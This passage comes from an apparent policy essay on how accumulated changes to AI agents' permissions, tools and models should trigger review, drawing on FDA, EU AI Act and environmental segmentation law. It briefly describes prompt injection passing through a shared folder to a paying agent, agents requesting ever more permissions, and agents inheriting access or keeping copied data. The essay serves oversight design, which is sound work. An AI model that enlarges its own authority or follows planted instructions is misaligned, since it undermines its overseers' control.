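The FDA's guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks manufacturers to describe the specific changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test each one, and what results an update must achieve before release. It also asks them to assess the impact of the changes individually and together, including how one might affect another. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided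 that accuracy on a separate set of test images does not fall below a stated level.

The FDA thus reviews the planned changes together before any of them happens. Congress also required that if a manufacturer later uses the updated device as a comparison for another device, it must use the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, so updates made without further review cannot become the standard for the next product.

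The EU's exception for planned changes is based on the same idea, but the FDA's version is more demanding. FDA staff review the plan, whereas many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems. The FDA also expects the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes, which makes it harder to get blanket permission in advance. A manufacturer that wanted its software to start adjusting a patient's dose instead of advising a doctor would very probably need a new submission, because both the risks and the intended use would change.

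Medical software is easier to review this way than a general office agent because it usually has one task, a known group of patients and an error rate that the manufacturer can measure. A plan for an agent would have to cover many tasks, some of which have no clear right answer.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers a review | Baseline | Do small changes add up? | Do new tools or permissions count? |
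|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The initial assessment | Unsettled | Yes, if they affect compliance or purpose |
| EU test for modified models | Using over a third of the original training compute | The original model | Unsettled | No |
| EU code of practice | A material change, or six months for top models | The last Model Report | Yes, in principle | Yes, if material |
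| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Models already analysed | Yes, by the next report | Only through their effect on risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model or a significant change | Existing reports | Yes, in principle | Yes, if significant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new model or a material improvement | Unclear | Unclear | Only as new capabilities |
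| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| FDA, 510(k) devices | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of use | The last cleared version | Yes | Yes, if they affect safety or use |

The rules that best count accumulated change apply to medical devices and to developers of the most powerful models, not to an ordinary company that expands an office agent. The developer of the model inside the invoice agent might have to review the new version that arrives at step 6, but none of these rules would require the company to review what that version can do with the agent's payments, memory and helpers.

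Most of the triggers also depend on words such as "material", "significant" or "substantial", and the organisation making the change usually decides first whether they apply. The exceptions are triggers based on computing power or a schedule. A change in an agent's permissions does not set off either kind, but a scheduled review can include such changes. It can also include changes that nobody proposed, such as HR staff gradually relying on a chat assistant to compare candidates.

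Dangerous combinations of permissions get even less attention. The FDA asks manufacturers how their planned changes affect one another, but none of the AI rules requires a review when an agent acquires a particular combination of permissions. Under most of these rules, giving the invoice agent the ability to send email at step 3 would require a review only if someone decided that this addition was significant on its own.

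## When no single reviewer controls all the parts

Most companies don't build every part of their office agents. They rent a model from a developer, connect tools from other suppliers and let employees decide what the agent works on. Each party controls part of the agent's authority or skill and can change that part without asking the others. So even a company that counts every change it makes can miss changes from outside.

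Suppose four parties each make one small change to the invoice agent in the same month:

| Who | What they control | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's skills and safeguards | A new version can follow a plan over several days |
| Tool supplier | What each tool does | The browser can fill in forms as well as read pages |
| The company | Permissions and approval rules | The payment limit rises from $500 to $800 |
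| An employee | Daily tasks and personal settings | The agent no longer asks before changing a regular supplier's details |

An attacker who had broken into a regular supplier's mailbox could now write to the agent for several days, get it to enter new bank details on a web form and receive a larger payment. No employee would see a request for approval. The company's running total would include the higher payment limit, but it would include the new model and the browser's new function only if their vendors announced them and someone at the company recorded them.

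The suppliers know even less about the finished agent. CERRE points out that even a company with few customers for its general-purpose system may have little idea how they have integrated it.

### Four hospital systems and one routine update

In a hypothetical case, CERRE shows how a change to one system can make another perform worse. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and each has passed its own conformity assessment:

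- System A estimates a surgical patient's risk of major complications or death within 30 days.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It reacts to smaller changes in high-risk patients than in low-risk ones, which spares staff from too many alarms.
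- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores, and the new scores may fall outside the range they tested, so C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

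CERRE gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a risk of 10% or more counts as high. The old version of A put the risk for many patients in their seventies at 12%, which was too high. The new version correctly puts it at 8%, so C now treats them as low-risk and raises an alarm only after a larger change in their vital signs. C's vendor chose that looser setting for a mostly younger group, and it may be too loose for these patients. If the alarm comes late, D may also free an intensive-care bed too early.

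A's vendor can show that its system has improved, and C's vendor can show that its own has not changed. Comparing the new version of A with every earlier version, which protects against bio-creep, would not reveal the problem, because A is better. To find it, someone has to test the systems together after the update. Only the hospital has all four systems, but it built none of them and may not realise from a routine update notice that some patients have changed risk class.

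### Segmentation by jurisdiction

Environmental regulators face a similar problem when different agencies approve different parts of a development. In *Seven County*, the U.S. Supreme Court excused agencies from studying separate projects that they do not regulate. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that this ruling brings back segmentation in another form, called "jurisdictional segmentation". Agencies can now leave out a stage of a project because another authority regulates it, rather than by dividing the project physically.

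Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States. The State Department's permit covered only the border crossing, but the department's 2014 impact statement estimated the greenhouse gases from extracting the oil, refining it and burning the fuel. Burning the fuel accounts for roughly 61% to 79% of the total. Under *Seven County*, the department could have studied only the much smaller emissions from building and running the pipeline and left out all three of these stages, because it regulates none of them.

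In 2018 a federal court also ordered the department to study Keystone XL's emissions together with those of another pipeline, Alberta Clipper. Paterson argues that a court could no longer order such a study when the lead agency regulates only one of the two projects. An agency could still choose to study the two together.

This rests on an argument that disclosure should not depend on control. Paterson reads a 1989 Supreme Court ruling about a ski resort as requiring the Forest Service to discuss ways to reduce the harm, even though the agency could not force the resort's operator to adopt them. The discussion was still useful because officials and the public learned from it what they would be accepting.

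### What a reviewer can act on

The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that an agency that cannot prevent an effect is not legally responsible for it. Other agencies regulated the oil wells and refineries that the Utah railway would serve, and other people would decide whether to drill. The majority thought making the railway board study these projects would cause speculation and delay, and turn a modest railway into "a scapegoat for everything that ensues".

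A model developer cannot examine every mailbox and bank account that customers connect to their AI agents. If every supplier had to review the whole agent, they would all repeat the same work with incomplete information. It would also be unfair to blame the developer because one customer had stopped checking payments.

However, the majority assumed that other authorities would review the other projects. Current AI rules may not require anyone to review the rest of the invoice agent.

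The majority also accepted that an agency may have to study a project's own effects even if they occur far away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. The hospital update is more like the run-off than like new oil wells. A's scores go straight into C, so the update can affect patients without anyone making a further decision. A's vendor could also prevent the harm by postponing the update.

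Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but gave a narrower reason, which is easier to apply to AI agents. She wrote that an agency must consider an effect only if doing so would produce "information on which the agency could act". The railway board could not have acted on a study of oil drilling. Railways must carry any goods customers reasonably ask them to carry, and the board had no power to reject a line because of harm that others would do with its cargo. An agency with more power to prevent harm would have a greater duty to study it. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* criticises the majority for not fully recognising this link between what an agency studies and what it can decide.

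A company that deploys an agent has more freedom than the railway board. The company cannot rewrite the model or a supplier's tool, but it can refuse to connect them, restrict their permissions or switch the agent off. Under Sotomayor's test, it should therefore study how all the parts behave together. A model developer can act on information about common uses, for example by adding safeguards for payments, but it can rarely do much about one customer's approval rules, so its review can reasonably be narrower.

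### Splitting a function to stay below a threshold

A company could also exploit these divisions deliberately. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes a country that requires strict assessments for high-risk AI systems. Firms respond by splitting a function across several components so that none reaches the legal threshold. Compliance improves on paper, but the harm continues or moves elsewhere.

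This scenario is not an empirical finding. Paz offers no data on how often firms do this, and the research behind the paper concerns engineering students at one Argentine university. The 15 projects on Madrid's ring road make the scenario plausible, but they aren't evidence of how common it is among AI companies.

Recruitment software could be split this way, with one component summarising CVs, another checking qualifications and a third comparing the candidates before an employee approves the shortlist. Each provider might classify its component as an exempt preparatory task under the EU AI Act, even though the components together do most of the selecting. Authorities can challenge a wrong classification, but first they would have to find out how the components are connected.

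Paz suggests that before adopting a threshold, regulators map whole chains of components and simulate how firms might react. They could then assess the chain that leads to a decision instead of each component. Splitting a system into components doesn't prove evasion on its own, though, because narrow components are also easier to test and restrict.

### Who becomes the provider

The EU AI Act deals with divided control partly by moving responsibility to whoever makes an important change. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a distributor, customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

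- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

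Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreements must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. CERRE finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden changes that would make its system high-risk could still have to help the provider under this requirement.

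These rules work well when one company turns a chat assistant into a recruitment tool, because the new provider is obvious. They help the hospital less. If the update to A is not a substantial modification, nobody becomes a new provider, so the duty to help a new provider never applies. C's vendor might secure advance warning through a written agreement, but only if A counts as a component used in C. Article 25 would not help with the invoice agent, since that agent is not a high-risk system.

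### Telling the others about a change

A duty to notify could cover changes that don't change who counts as the provider. The AI Act requires little notification of this kind. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies another company's system to tell the original provider. It is also unclear how far providers must watch for changes their customers make.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that a provider may not even be able to identify every company whose products contribute to its system. It therefore proposes passing information between companies that already have contracts with each other. Companies would publish some of it, share some in confidence and give the most sensitive material to regulators. In the hospital example, A's vendor would notify the hospital, which would notify the vendors of B and C.

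This is more practical than asking every supplier to contact every other, but anyone who considers the information routine may not pass it on. The duty should therefore depend on whether a change affects something others rely on, such as the meaning of a risk score, not on whether the change is legally substantial. If suppliers had to announce every correction, recipients would probably stop reading the notices, as many users do with an agent's permission requests.

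Someone also has to be responsible for acting on a notice. A lead reviewer could assess all the parts together and decide whether the agent may keep running. The company that deploys the agent is usually the best candidate for this role, because it chose the parts and can disconnect them. In CERRE's case, this would be the hospital. The lead reviewer's job has to include the combined effects of the parts, because a reviewer who could ignore everything outside their own organisation would recreate the problem Paterson describes.

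A small company may lack the expertise to test a model, or the bargaining power to get documents from a large developer. CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to lead in guiding national authorities. That would make their decisions more consistent, but it would not provide a reviewer for each agent.

### Producing information that everyone can use

Shared information would make a lead reviewer's job easier. In *Information*, a book chapter on laws about cumulative environmental harm, Nelson (2025) argues that regulatory systems should be "information-makers" rather than "information-takers". Under this approach, the law would require someone to collect comparable data, combine them and make them available. The data should cover unregulated activities, which existing rules often overlook.

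State water plans in Australia's Murray-Darling river basin, for example, must provide for monitoring unregulated uses, such as tree plantations and household withdrawals, in case they add up to a significant loss of water. In parts of Queensland where gas projects overlap, an independent office models their combined effects on groundwater. Each developer then uses the model to identify its own project's effects without having to investigate all its neighbours.

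A similar body for AI could record changes to widely used models and tools, and the failures companies find when they combine them. A hospital could then learn from another hospital's tests. Trade secrets would be an obstacle. Nelson cites British rules that require the release of some oil and gas data after two or five years, but such a delay would be far too long for software that changes every month.

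Compulsory sharing can also backfire. Queensland's proposal for a power to demand farmers' fertiliser data led to the deletion of a decade of voluntarily collected data. A company might similarly keep fewer records of its agent's permissions if it expected regulators to use them against it. Businesses are more willing to share when they benefit. Nelson describes an Australian scheme to share data from earlier projects, which should shorten the assessment of new ones by six to twelve months. Even with shared information, someone still needs the power to stop a harmful change.

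### Fixed versions and fresh consent

A supplier can change a tool much faster than a regulator can collect data about it. Companies usually approve a tool by name, but the name does not determine what the tool does. A supplier that runs the tool on its own servers can change it without the company installing anything. The supplier might add a function, send data to another service or rewrite the description of when the model should use the tool. The agent's list of permissions would stay the same, but the old approval would now cover behaviour that nobody had reviewed. A vendor that replaces the model inside its product creates the same problem.

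A fixed version prevents this. The agent keeps using the version that reviewers tested until the company decides to move to another. This also gives reviewers a stable baseline. The hospital could keep the old version of A while running the new one on the same patients without acting on its scores. Staff could then see which patients would change risk class and whether C's alarms would come later. During the delay, however, elderly patients would continue to get less accurate scores. Fixed versions can also miss security repairs, and the live data or web pages that the software uses can still change.

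Where a supplier does not offer fixed versions, the company should require fresh consent before the agent can use a changed tool. The request should go to the person responsible for the whole agent, because Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that a user in the middle of a task is a poor choice. To keep requests few enough for people to read, the company could limit them to changes in what the tool can do, where it sends data, or what its results mean to other systems. It could install urgent security repairs at once and review them afterwards.

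Fresh consent works only if the company knows the tool has changed. The company can use contracts to require suppliers to announce changes, and it can regularly repeat a fixed set of test tasks to catch changes they did not announce.

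## Which legal tests work for AI agents

A company that records every change to its agent, including its suppliers' changes, still has to decide which changes to review together. Environmental lawyers have argued for half a century over the same question about roads, mines and pipelines, but only some of the tests they developed work for software.

### Earlier comparisons

Writers on AI who borrow from environmental law have mostly borrowed the impact statement. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed something similar for automated decision systems in public agencies. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) sorts such proposals into three main types: those modelled on NEPA, those modelled on the EU's data protection assessments, and a questionnaire that Canadian government agencies fill in. The questionnaire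 has about 60 questions, and the total score puts a system into one of four bands, with stricter duties for higher bands.

Few writers have discussed splitting, and apparently none has applied the courts' segmentation tests to AI agents. The nearest parallel is Paz's scenario in which firms spread a function across several components. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a similar gap in rules based on training compute. Training a more capable model from scratch would bring a developer under the rules, but fine-tuning an existing model that is below the threshold might not. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) makes the small-steps argument about surveillance, where devices such as doorbell cameras each challenge privacy norms less than one large intrusion would.

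Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, give a reason not to copy environmental law too closely. They argue that American officials could evaluate effects only piecemeal, so impact statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to account. In their view, AI documentation has inherited this fault. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot built from several models and safety filters. A separate report on each classifier would not explain how the chatbot behaves. They criticize the impact statement but do not discuss the rule against segmentation, which courts developed to counter piecemeal review.

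### The argument for borrowing

The case for applying the segmentation rules to agents has five premises:

- The harm depends on the total change, so a reviewer who judges only the latest step can miss it.
- A reviewer can tell which steps are related.
- A reviewer can foresee later steps well enough to take them into account.
- The review comes before the company has committed itself.
- Someone outside the company can enforce the duty to review.

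The argument fails if the harm does not depend on the total or if nobody can tell which steps are related. It can still hold despite problems with the other premises. A company that cannot foresee the next step can still review the past ones, and it can enforce its own rules if no outsider can.

*Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law* (Nelson, 2025) describes cumulative problems as small harms that build up from many actors and have uncertain, interacting effects. The invoice agent fits this description well because its email, payments and unattended hours interact, and a different department may have added each one.

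However, unlike felling a hectare of forest, giving an agent a permission does no harm if the agent never uses it. Some additions even reduce risk, such as a tool that checks new bank details against a verified record. The harm does depend on the agent's accumulated capabilities, but mainly because some are dangerous in combination, and a running total can miss those combinations.

### Almost every tool is useful alone

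American courts often ask whether a project has independent utility, meaning it would be worth doing even without the related projects. Nearly all of the company's eight changes to its invoice agent would pass this test. The supplier database helps the agent find a contact, and a browser helps it look up a company. Payments, memory and a better model would each be useful alone. Even overnight work has some use by itself, because the agent could prepare drafts for the morning. The company could therefore call the changes eight separate projects and never review them together.

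A test that asks whether the tools help one another gives the opposite result. Eight changes form 28 pairs, and in most pairs the two changes are more useful together than apart. The D.C. Circuit refused to join roads on this basis in the dispute over Interstate 270. An agent's tools are much like a road network, since the same model can use any of them in any order.

Evidence of usefulness is also too easy to produce. A request from the purchasing team proves little about a new tool, just as the customers' contracts proved little about the pipeline upgrade.

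The main weakness of the independent utility test is that it measures a tool's benefits, while the danger comes from what the tool makes possible alongside the others. A tool's usefulness on its own is therefore not evidence that it is a separate undertaking. The test still helps when a tool is useless alone, because that is good evidence of a larger undertaking. Suppose the company connects its agent to the bank but sets the payment limit at zero. Like the bridge at Ashchurch, the connection has almost no purpose unless something else follows, so a reviewer should assume that payments are coming.

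Two other legal tests identify related steps better. In the case about Madrid's ring road, the CJEU told the Spanish judges to consider how the works affected one another. For an agent, this means asking what someone could do with the browser and email together that they could not do with either alone. Under the American test for connected actions, steps are connected if one could not go ahead without another. A company can often check this in its software. For example, a helper agent cannot make payments unless the main agent has a payment tool to pass on. But this test would not connect the browser and email, since each works without the other.

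The logical end points test is of little use for a general assistant, where adding a browser or a memory is like adding a road to the network. It is more useful when an agent's job has a fixed sequence, such as receiving, checking, querying and paying an invoice. An agent that takes over these stages one at a time resembles the gas pipeline, where the later projects filled the gaps left by the first, so a reviewer could reasonably treat the whole sequence as one undertaking.

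### Steps taken close together

If a company adds four tools to an agent in a month, someone should probably review them together. Closeness in time is easy to check and hard to dispute. But the *Kleppe* rule covers only proposals pending at the same time, and a company can approve a new tool within an hour, so two requests made on the same day might never be pending together.

For AI agents, a long gap between two steps is much weaker evidence that they are separate, even though the D.C. Circuit would have given it weight in the pipeline case. A year of safe browsing by an agent that could not send email is little evidence of what will happen once the agent can do both.

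A manager who wants to avoid review may also only have to wait until the next quarter, whereas a pipeline company that delays an upgrade for ten years gives up ten years of income from it. Closeness in time should therefore count as a reason to join steps, but only a full review should separate them, however much time passes between them.

### Plans as evidence

A company's plans are better evidence of whether its projects are connected than the projects' timing is. In the pipeline case, the D.C. Circuit pointed to Tennessee Gas's contract with a customer, EQT Energy, for the first upgrade. The contract allowed the price to change if the company built a suitable later project within a set period. The court concluded that the two sides had expected the upgrades to benefit one another.

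Companies leave similar evidence about agents in product plans, budgets and contracts with suppliers. Suppose the business case for connecting the invoice agent to the supplier database includes the salaries the company will save once the agent pays invoices itself. The reviewer should then consider payments when reviewing step 1, because the company is already counting the savings from them. The Ashchurch ruling rests on the same reasoning.

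The pipeline ruling repeats a principle from 1973 that agencies must make reasonable forecasts but need not foresee the unforeseeable. Similarly, a reviewer can assume that the supplier will release a better model next year and ask which permissions would then need to be reviewed again, without knowing exactly what that model will do.

The absence of a plan proves little, because an agent that drifts has no plan behind it, and a rule that relied on documents would give managers a reason not to write any. Some effects also can't be predicted from a plan. Paz distinguishes what an assessor can examine before a system is in use, such as its components and how they connect, from what appears only afterwards, such as how well people actually oversee it. A foreseeable plan is therefore a good reason to start a wide review early, but someone still has to check the effects later.

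### What a company can undo

Environmental reviews have to come early because nobody can restore an old forest after it is cut down. A company can remove an agent's permissions in minutes, so a late review of an agent is more useful than a late review of a pipeline. If the company finds a dangerous combination of permissions, it can break up the combination that day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, recommends checking permissions continuously and revoking them automatically.

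This works only if the company can still manage without the permission. By then it may have moved the employees who used to check invoices to other jobs, and suppliers may expect payment within a day. The remaining staff may also be out of practice, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. Revoking the permission is still technically easy but would now cause a backlog, so the manager has a strong reason to keep it.

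Revocation also does not undo past harm, such as a payment to a fraudster or a data leak. An agent may keep copied information after losing access to the source, as Microsoft's Copilot did.

The legal test of whether a first stage commits officials to a second is still useful, but a reviewer has to look for different commitments. The company may spend very little on an agent's new tool, and that money matters less than layoffs, contracts that promise faster payment, or losing the people who can do the job by hand. If the company plans any of these, the review should come first, as it would before building a road.

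### Boundaries, records and speed

An environmental reviewer can use a river basin as a rough boundary for a review. An AI agent has no comparable location, and its name is a poor substitute because a risk can span several agents. Suppose one agent reads web pages and saves notes in a shared folder, and another reads the folder and pays suppliers. Neither looks especially dangerous alone, but an attacker could put instructions on a web page that reach the paying agent through the folder. The two agents need a review that covers both, as two mines draining into one stream would.

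*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more useful boundary by advising providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. With this inventory, a reviewer could see that a new permission lets the agent affect suppliers' employees for the first time, even if it uses the same mailbox as before. Shi and DiFranzo argue that permissions themselves should specify people as well as resources. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel another person's meeting.

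Companies have a large advantage over environmental regulators because software can record its own changes. Ecologists may have to work out the past state of a landscape from old photographs. A company that has kept an agent's old settings and can still get the old model can run last year's agent beside the current one and compare them. Mehta and colleagues favour documentation called Reward Reports partly because it includes a log of changes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

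But logs help only if someone uses them. Even then, they may miss a change on a supplier's server, and they will not show that an employee has stopped reading the agent's messages.

The speed of change makes this harder, because a NEPA assessment can take a year, while an agent may gain several permissions in a day. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions daily. Most of these decisions use authority the agents already have, although an approval can turn into a lasting permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents' only alternative to constant requests tended to be automated AI safeguards that users cannot always control.

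Courts weigh several factors over months to decide whether projects belong together. Nobody can do this for every permission an AI agent is given. A company needs simple rules that software can apply to each one, and should save the slower weighing of factors for the few cases those rules flag.

### Few outsiders can sue

The rule against segmentation had force because environmental groups could sue agencies. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on the lessons of environmental assessment for algorithms, explains that people can sue under NEPA if an agency's action adversely affects them. It argues that who is accountable to whom matters more than what a report has to contain, and says that litigation helped bring concerns such as environmental justice into assessments.

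Outsiders usually have no official decision to challenge when a company uses an ordinary office agent, because the company needs no permit for it. A supplier also cannot see that the agent handling its invoices has started working overnight, the way a neighbour can see a bulldozer. If the agent leaks the supplier's bank details, the supplier may be able to sue for the loss, but by then it is too late to demand a review.

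A legal duty to assess agents would not fully solve this. Selbst argues that any assessment will depend on expertise and information that only the developers have, which gives them some discretion, and that their concern for profit and liability will affect how they use it. Outside assessors may not be much more independent if the companies pay them. Selbst still expects assessments to produce records that help lawmakers later, even if companies comply imperfectly.

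The environmental record also gives no reason to rely on outside enforcement alone. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, finds the environmental side's defeat in *Seven County* unsurprising to some extent, given that side's record in the Supreme Court. Challengers have won in lower courts, as the pipeline case shows, but usually after years of work by organised groups, and no comparable groups monitor companies' invoice agents.

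A company has its own reason to review an agent that could pay a fraudster, because it would lose the money. It has less reason to worry about harm to its suppliers or job applicants. The premise that someone outside the company will enforce the rules is therefore the one that fails most clearly, and it fails where the people at risk are not in charge.

### A verdict on each test

| Legal test | Verdict for agents | Why |
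|---|---|---|
| Independent utility | Fails as a reason to separate steps | Almost every tool is useful alone, though a useless one suggests a larger plan |
| Logical end points | Transfers with changes | It suits a job with fixed stages, but not a general assistant |
| One step cannot go ahead without another | Transfers | Software often shows the dependency, but many dangerous pairs have none |
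| How the steps' effects interact | Transfers | This is where most of the danger comes from |
| Proposals pending at the same time | Fails | Companies can approve steps too quickly for them to overlap |
| Closeness in time | Transfers with changes | It can join steps, but a gap should not separate them |
| A foreseeable later phase | Transfers | Plans, budgets and contracts are good evidence, but their absence proves little |
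| No need to prove evasion | Transfers | Drift and self-expansion produce the same agent without any evasion |
| Commitment to a later stage | Transfers with changes | Lost staff and new promises matter more than money spent |
| Physical works | Fails | An agent can do far more without any construction or new software |
| Cumulative effects | Transfers with changes | Data flows and affected people have to replace geography |
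| A fixed pollution budget | Transfers with changes | It works for dollars or hours, but authority as a whole has no natural unit |
| Challenges by outsiders in court | Fails for most private agents | Outsiders rarely know about a step or have a decision to challenge |

### Five hard cases

Suppose the company gives its agent a browser in January and lets it send email without approval the following January, with no full review in between. The two steps still count together, because the agent can combine them just as if it had received both on the same day. The gap may even call for more care, because *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. If a full review in June had covered the agent with its browser, the browser would no longer count towards the running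 total, but it would still count when a reviewer asks whether email completes a dangerous set.

Replacing an agent's model is also a step, even if its permissions stay the same, and sometimes a large one. Its size depends on whether the reasons the last review accepted the agent still hold. For example, reviewers may have allowed payments partly because the old model lost track of any plan that lasted more than an hour, which made a long deception unlikely. That reason no longer holds if the new model can work for days. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system based on this principle. When an assumption behind an agent's authority no longer holds, someone has to re-evaluate the evidence that depended on it before that evidence can continue to justify consequential actions. A replacement that leaves all the old assumptions intact can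 count as a small step, but the company has to test the new model to find out, rather than rely on its version number or its supplier's description.

Heavier use is a harder case because nobody has changed anything. Suppose the invoice agent handled 50 invoices a month at its last review and now handles 5,000. If it still gets 99% right, its mistakes have risen from one every two months to 50 a month. An employee who can check 50 replies a month used to see all of them and now sees 1%. The agent now does far more unchecked work, so its autonomy has grown even though its settings are the same.

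Growth like this would not count as a project under the Brussels airport ruling, but an agent's logs can show reviewers clearly when to act, even without any building work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments should cover harm that develops through repeated use and across connected systems, but warns against assuming that repeated use is harmful. A sensible compromise is for each full review to state the volume of use it assumed, and for the company to review the agent again when use goes well beyond that. The flight limit in the airport's later permit is a better model than the definition of a project. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests similar limits for agents, including on their budgets and how often they call other software.

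The next case is a tool that is harmless on its own but completes a dangerous set. Suppose an agent that can already read private files and browse the web is given a calendar tool to arrange meetings. The tool would score 1 or 2 on most scales. But if it can invite people outside the company, an attacker could have the agent put private data in an invitation. The company should therefore review it fully, however low its score. Ireland's thresholds for new forests, which were based only on size, failed in court for a similar reason. This rule could lead companies to review trivial tools, but they can often avoid that by making a tool weaker, for example by limiting invitations to colleagues, so that the set stays incomplete.

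The last case is an agent that requests its own permissions. While trying to settle a disputed invoice, it asks for access to the contracts folder, then to the legal team's mailbox, then for the power to issue credit notes. Each request is more likely to succeed because it fits the task. Two of the programmers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they were wary of requests that seemed unrelated to what they had asked for. That is a reasonable way to spot a hijacked agent, but it gives less protection against a series of relevant requests. Segmentation law has a better approach here because it treats a close connection between steps as a reason for a wider review. The company should count all the requests together, and should not accept the agent's explanation of why it needs a tool as evidence that the tool is a separate matter.

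The agent also must not decide whether its own authority grows. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a system in which an agent cannot enlarge its authority merely by learning or acquiring a new ability. Its working authority can grow only up to a ceiling set by the person it acts for, and only with enough evidence and under a policy that someone else has authorised. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes separate "meta-permissions" that would control which permissions an agent may pass to other agents. An outside verifier could check a proposed transfer when the agent cannot judge whether the recipient is trustworthy.

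Both are designs, and neither shows how well such controls work in a real company. GitHub's coding agent already has a simpler ceiling. It can save its work to a separate branch of a project but cannot send it directly to the main branch. Within a ceiling like this, the company should let the agent request more access freely and should answer small requests quickly. If every request led to a full review, employees would have a reason to grant broad access at the start to avoid later requests.

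## A review procedure that counts accumulated change

A company has to answer small requests quickly without letting them add up to an agent that nobody has assessed. The table sets out a procedure for doing this. Each part has a counterpart in existing practice, but using them together to control AI agents is a proposal, and there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

| Part of the procedure | Closest existing practice | What would be new |
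|---|---|---|
| A register of each agent's authority | Lists of employees' access rights | Autonomy settings, model and tool versions, and expected workload |
| A baseline fixed at the last full review | The FDA's comparison with the last cleared device | A saved copy of the agent that reviewers can run |
| A running total | The Clean Air Act's increments | Scores for tools, permissions and autonomy |
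| A combination rule | Meta's Rule of Two | A compulsory full review |
| A limit on time and use | Anthropic's regular risk reports and Brussels airport's flight limit | Limits for each agent |
| A hold on related changes during a review | Freezes on software changes before a release | A hold on new authority |
| Permissions that expire | Temporary logins and reviews of employees' access | Expiry as the default for agents |
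| An independent decision-maker | FDA staff who review manufacturers' plans | The same separation inside a company |
| A tested way back | Practice runs of restoring data from backups | Restoring the agent's memory and the staff's ability to do the work |

### The register and the baseline

The register's entry for each agent lists its tools, what each permission allows, which actions need a person's approval, the versions of the model and tools, and any helper agents. It also states how much work the company expects the agent to do, who approved each permission and when it expires. Software should block any permission that is not on the register. Otherwise an agent could still gain access by inheriting an engineer's, as Kiro did at Amazon.

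For the baseline, the company saves the agent's settings, instructions, memory and test cases so that reviewers can later run the old version beside the new one, which a written description would not allow. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the saved test results are the best remaining evidence of how the old version behaved. The reviewers also write down why they accepted the agent, for example because an employee reads every message before it goes out.

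Only a full review can set a new baseline. The company also keeps the older baselines, so that reviewers can spot a decline too slow to show up between one review and the next.

### Three triggers for a full review

Software can check each request as it arrives, adding the request's score to the running total and comparing the resulting permissions with a list of dangerous combinations. The company might require a full review when the total reaches 10, when the permissions would include a dangerous combination, when a year has passed since the last review, or when the agent's workload is double what that review assumed. A request that meets none of these conditions is approved immediately.

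Teams have a reason to argue for low scores, because a low score can avoid a review. Suppose a manager gets unattended overnight work rated at 4 instead of 5. The invoice agent's total at step 8 is then 9, one point short of a review. But if the company also requires a review whenever an agent combines payments with unattended work, the agent still gets one.

The company can make the scores harder to manipulate by fixing and publishing them in advance. Someone outside the team should also rescore a random sample of small changes, perhaps one in twenty, and correct the running total where a score was too low. Removing a permission should not reduce the total. Otherwise a team could offset a powerful new tool by giving up several permissions it never used, much as a power plant can count past reductions in pollution against a new source.

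The yearly review covers changes that nobody requested, such as an employee who has stopped reading the agent's drafts.

### Holding related changes

While reviewers are assessing the invoice agent's power to send email, the purchasing team may ask for the agent to make payments too. If the company grants the request, the reviewers will be assessing an outdated set of powers. The company should therefore postpone any expansion of the agent's authority that involves the same data or tools, or affects the same people, until the review ends. Unrelated changes and reductions in authority can go ahead.

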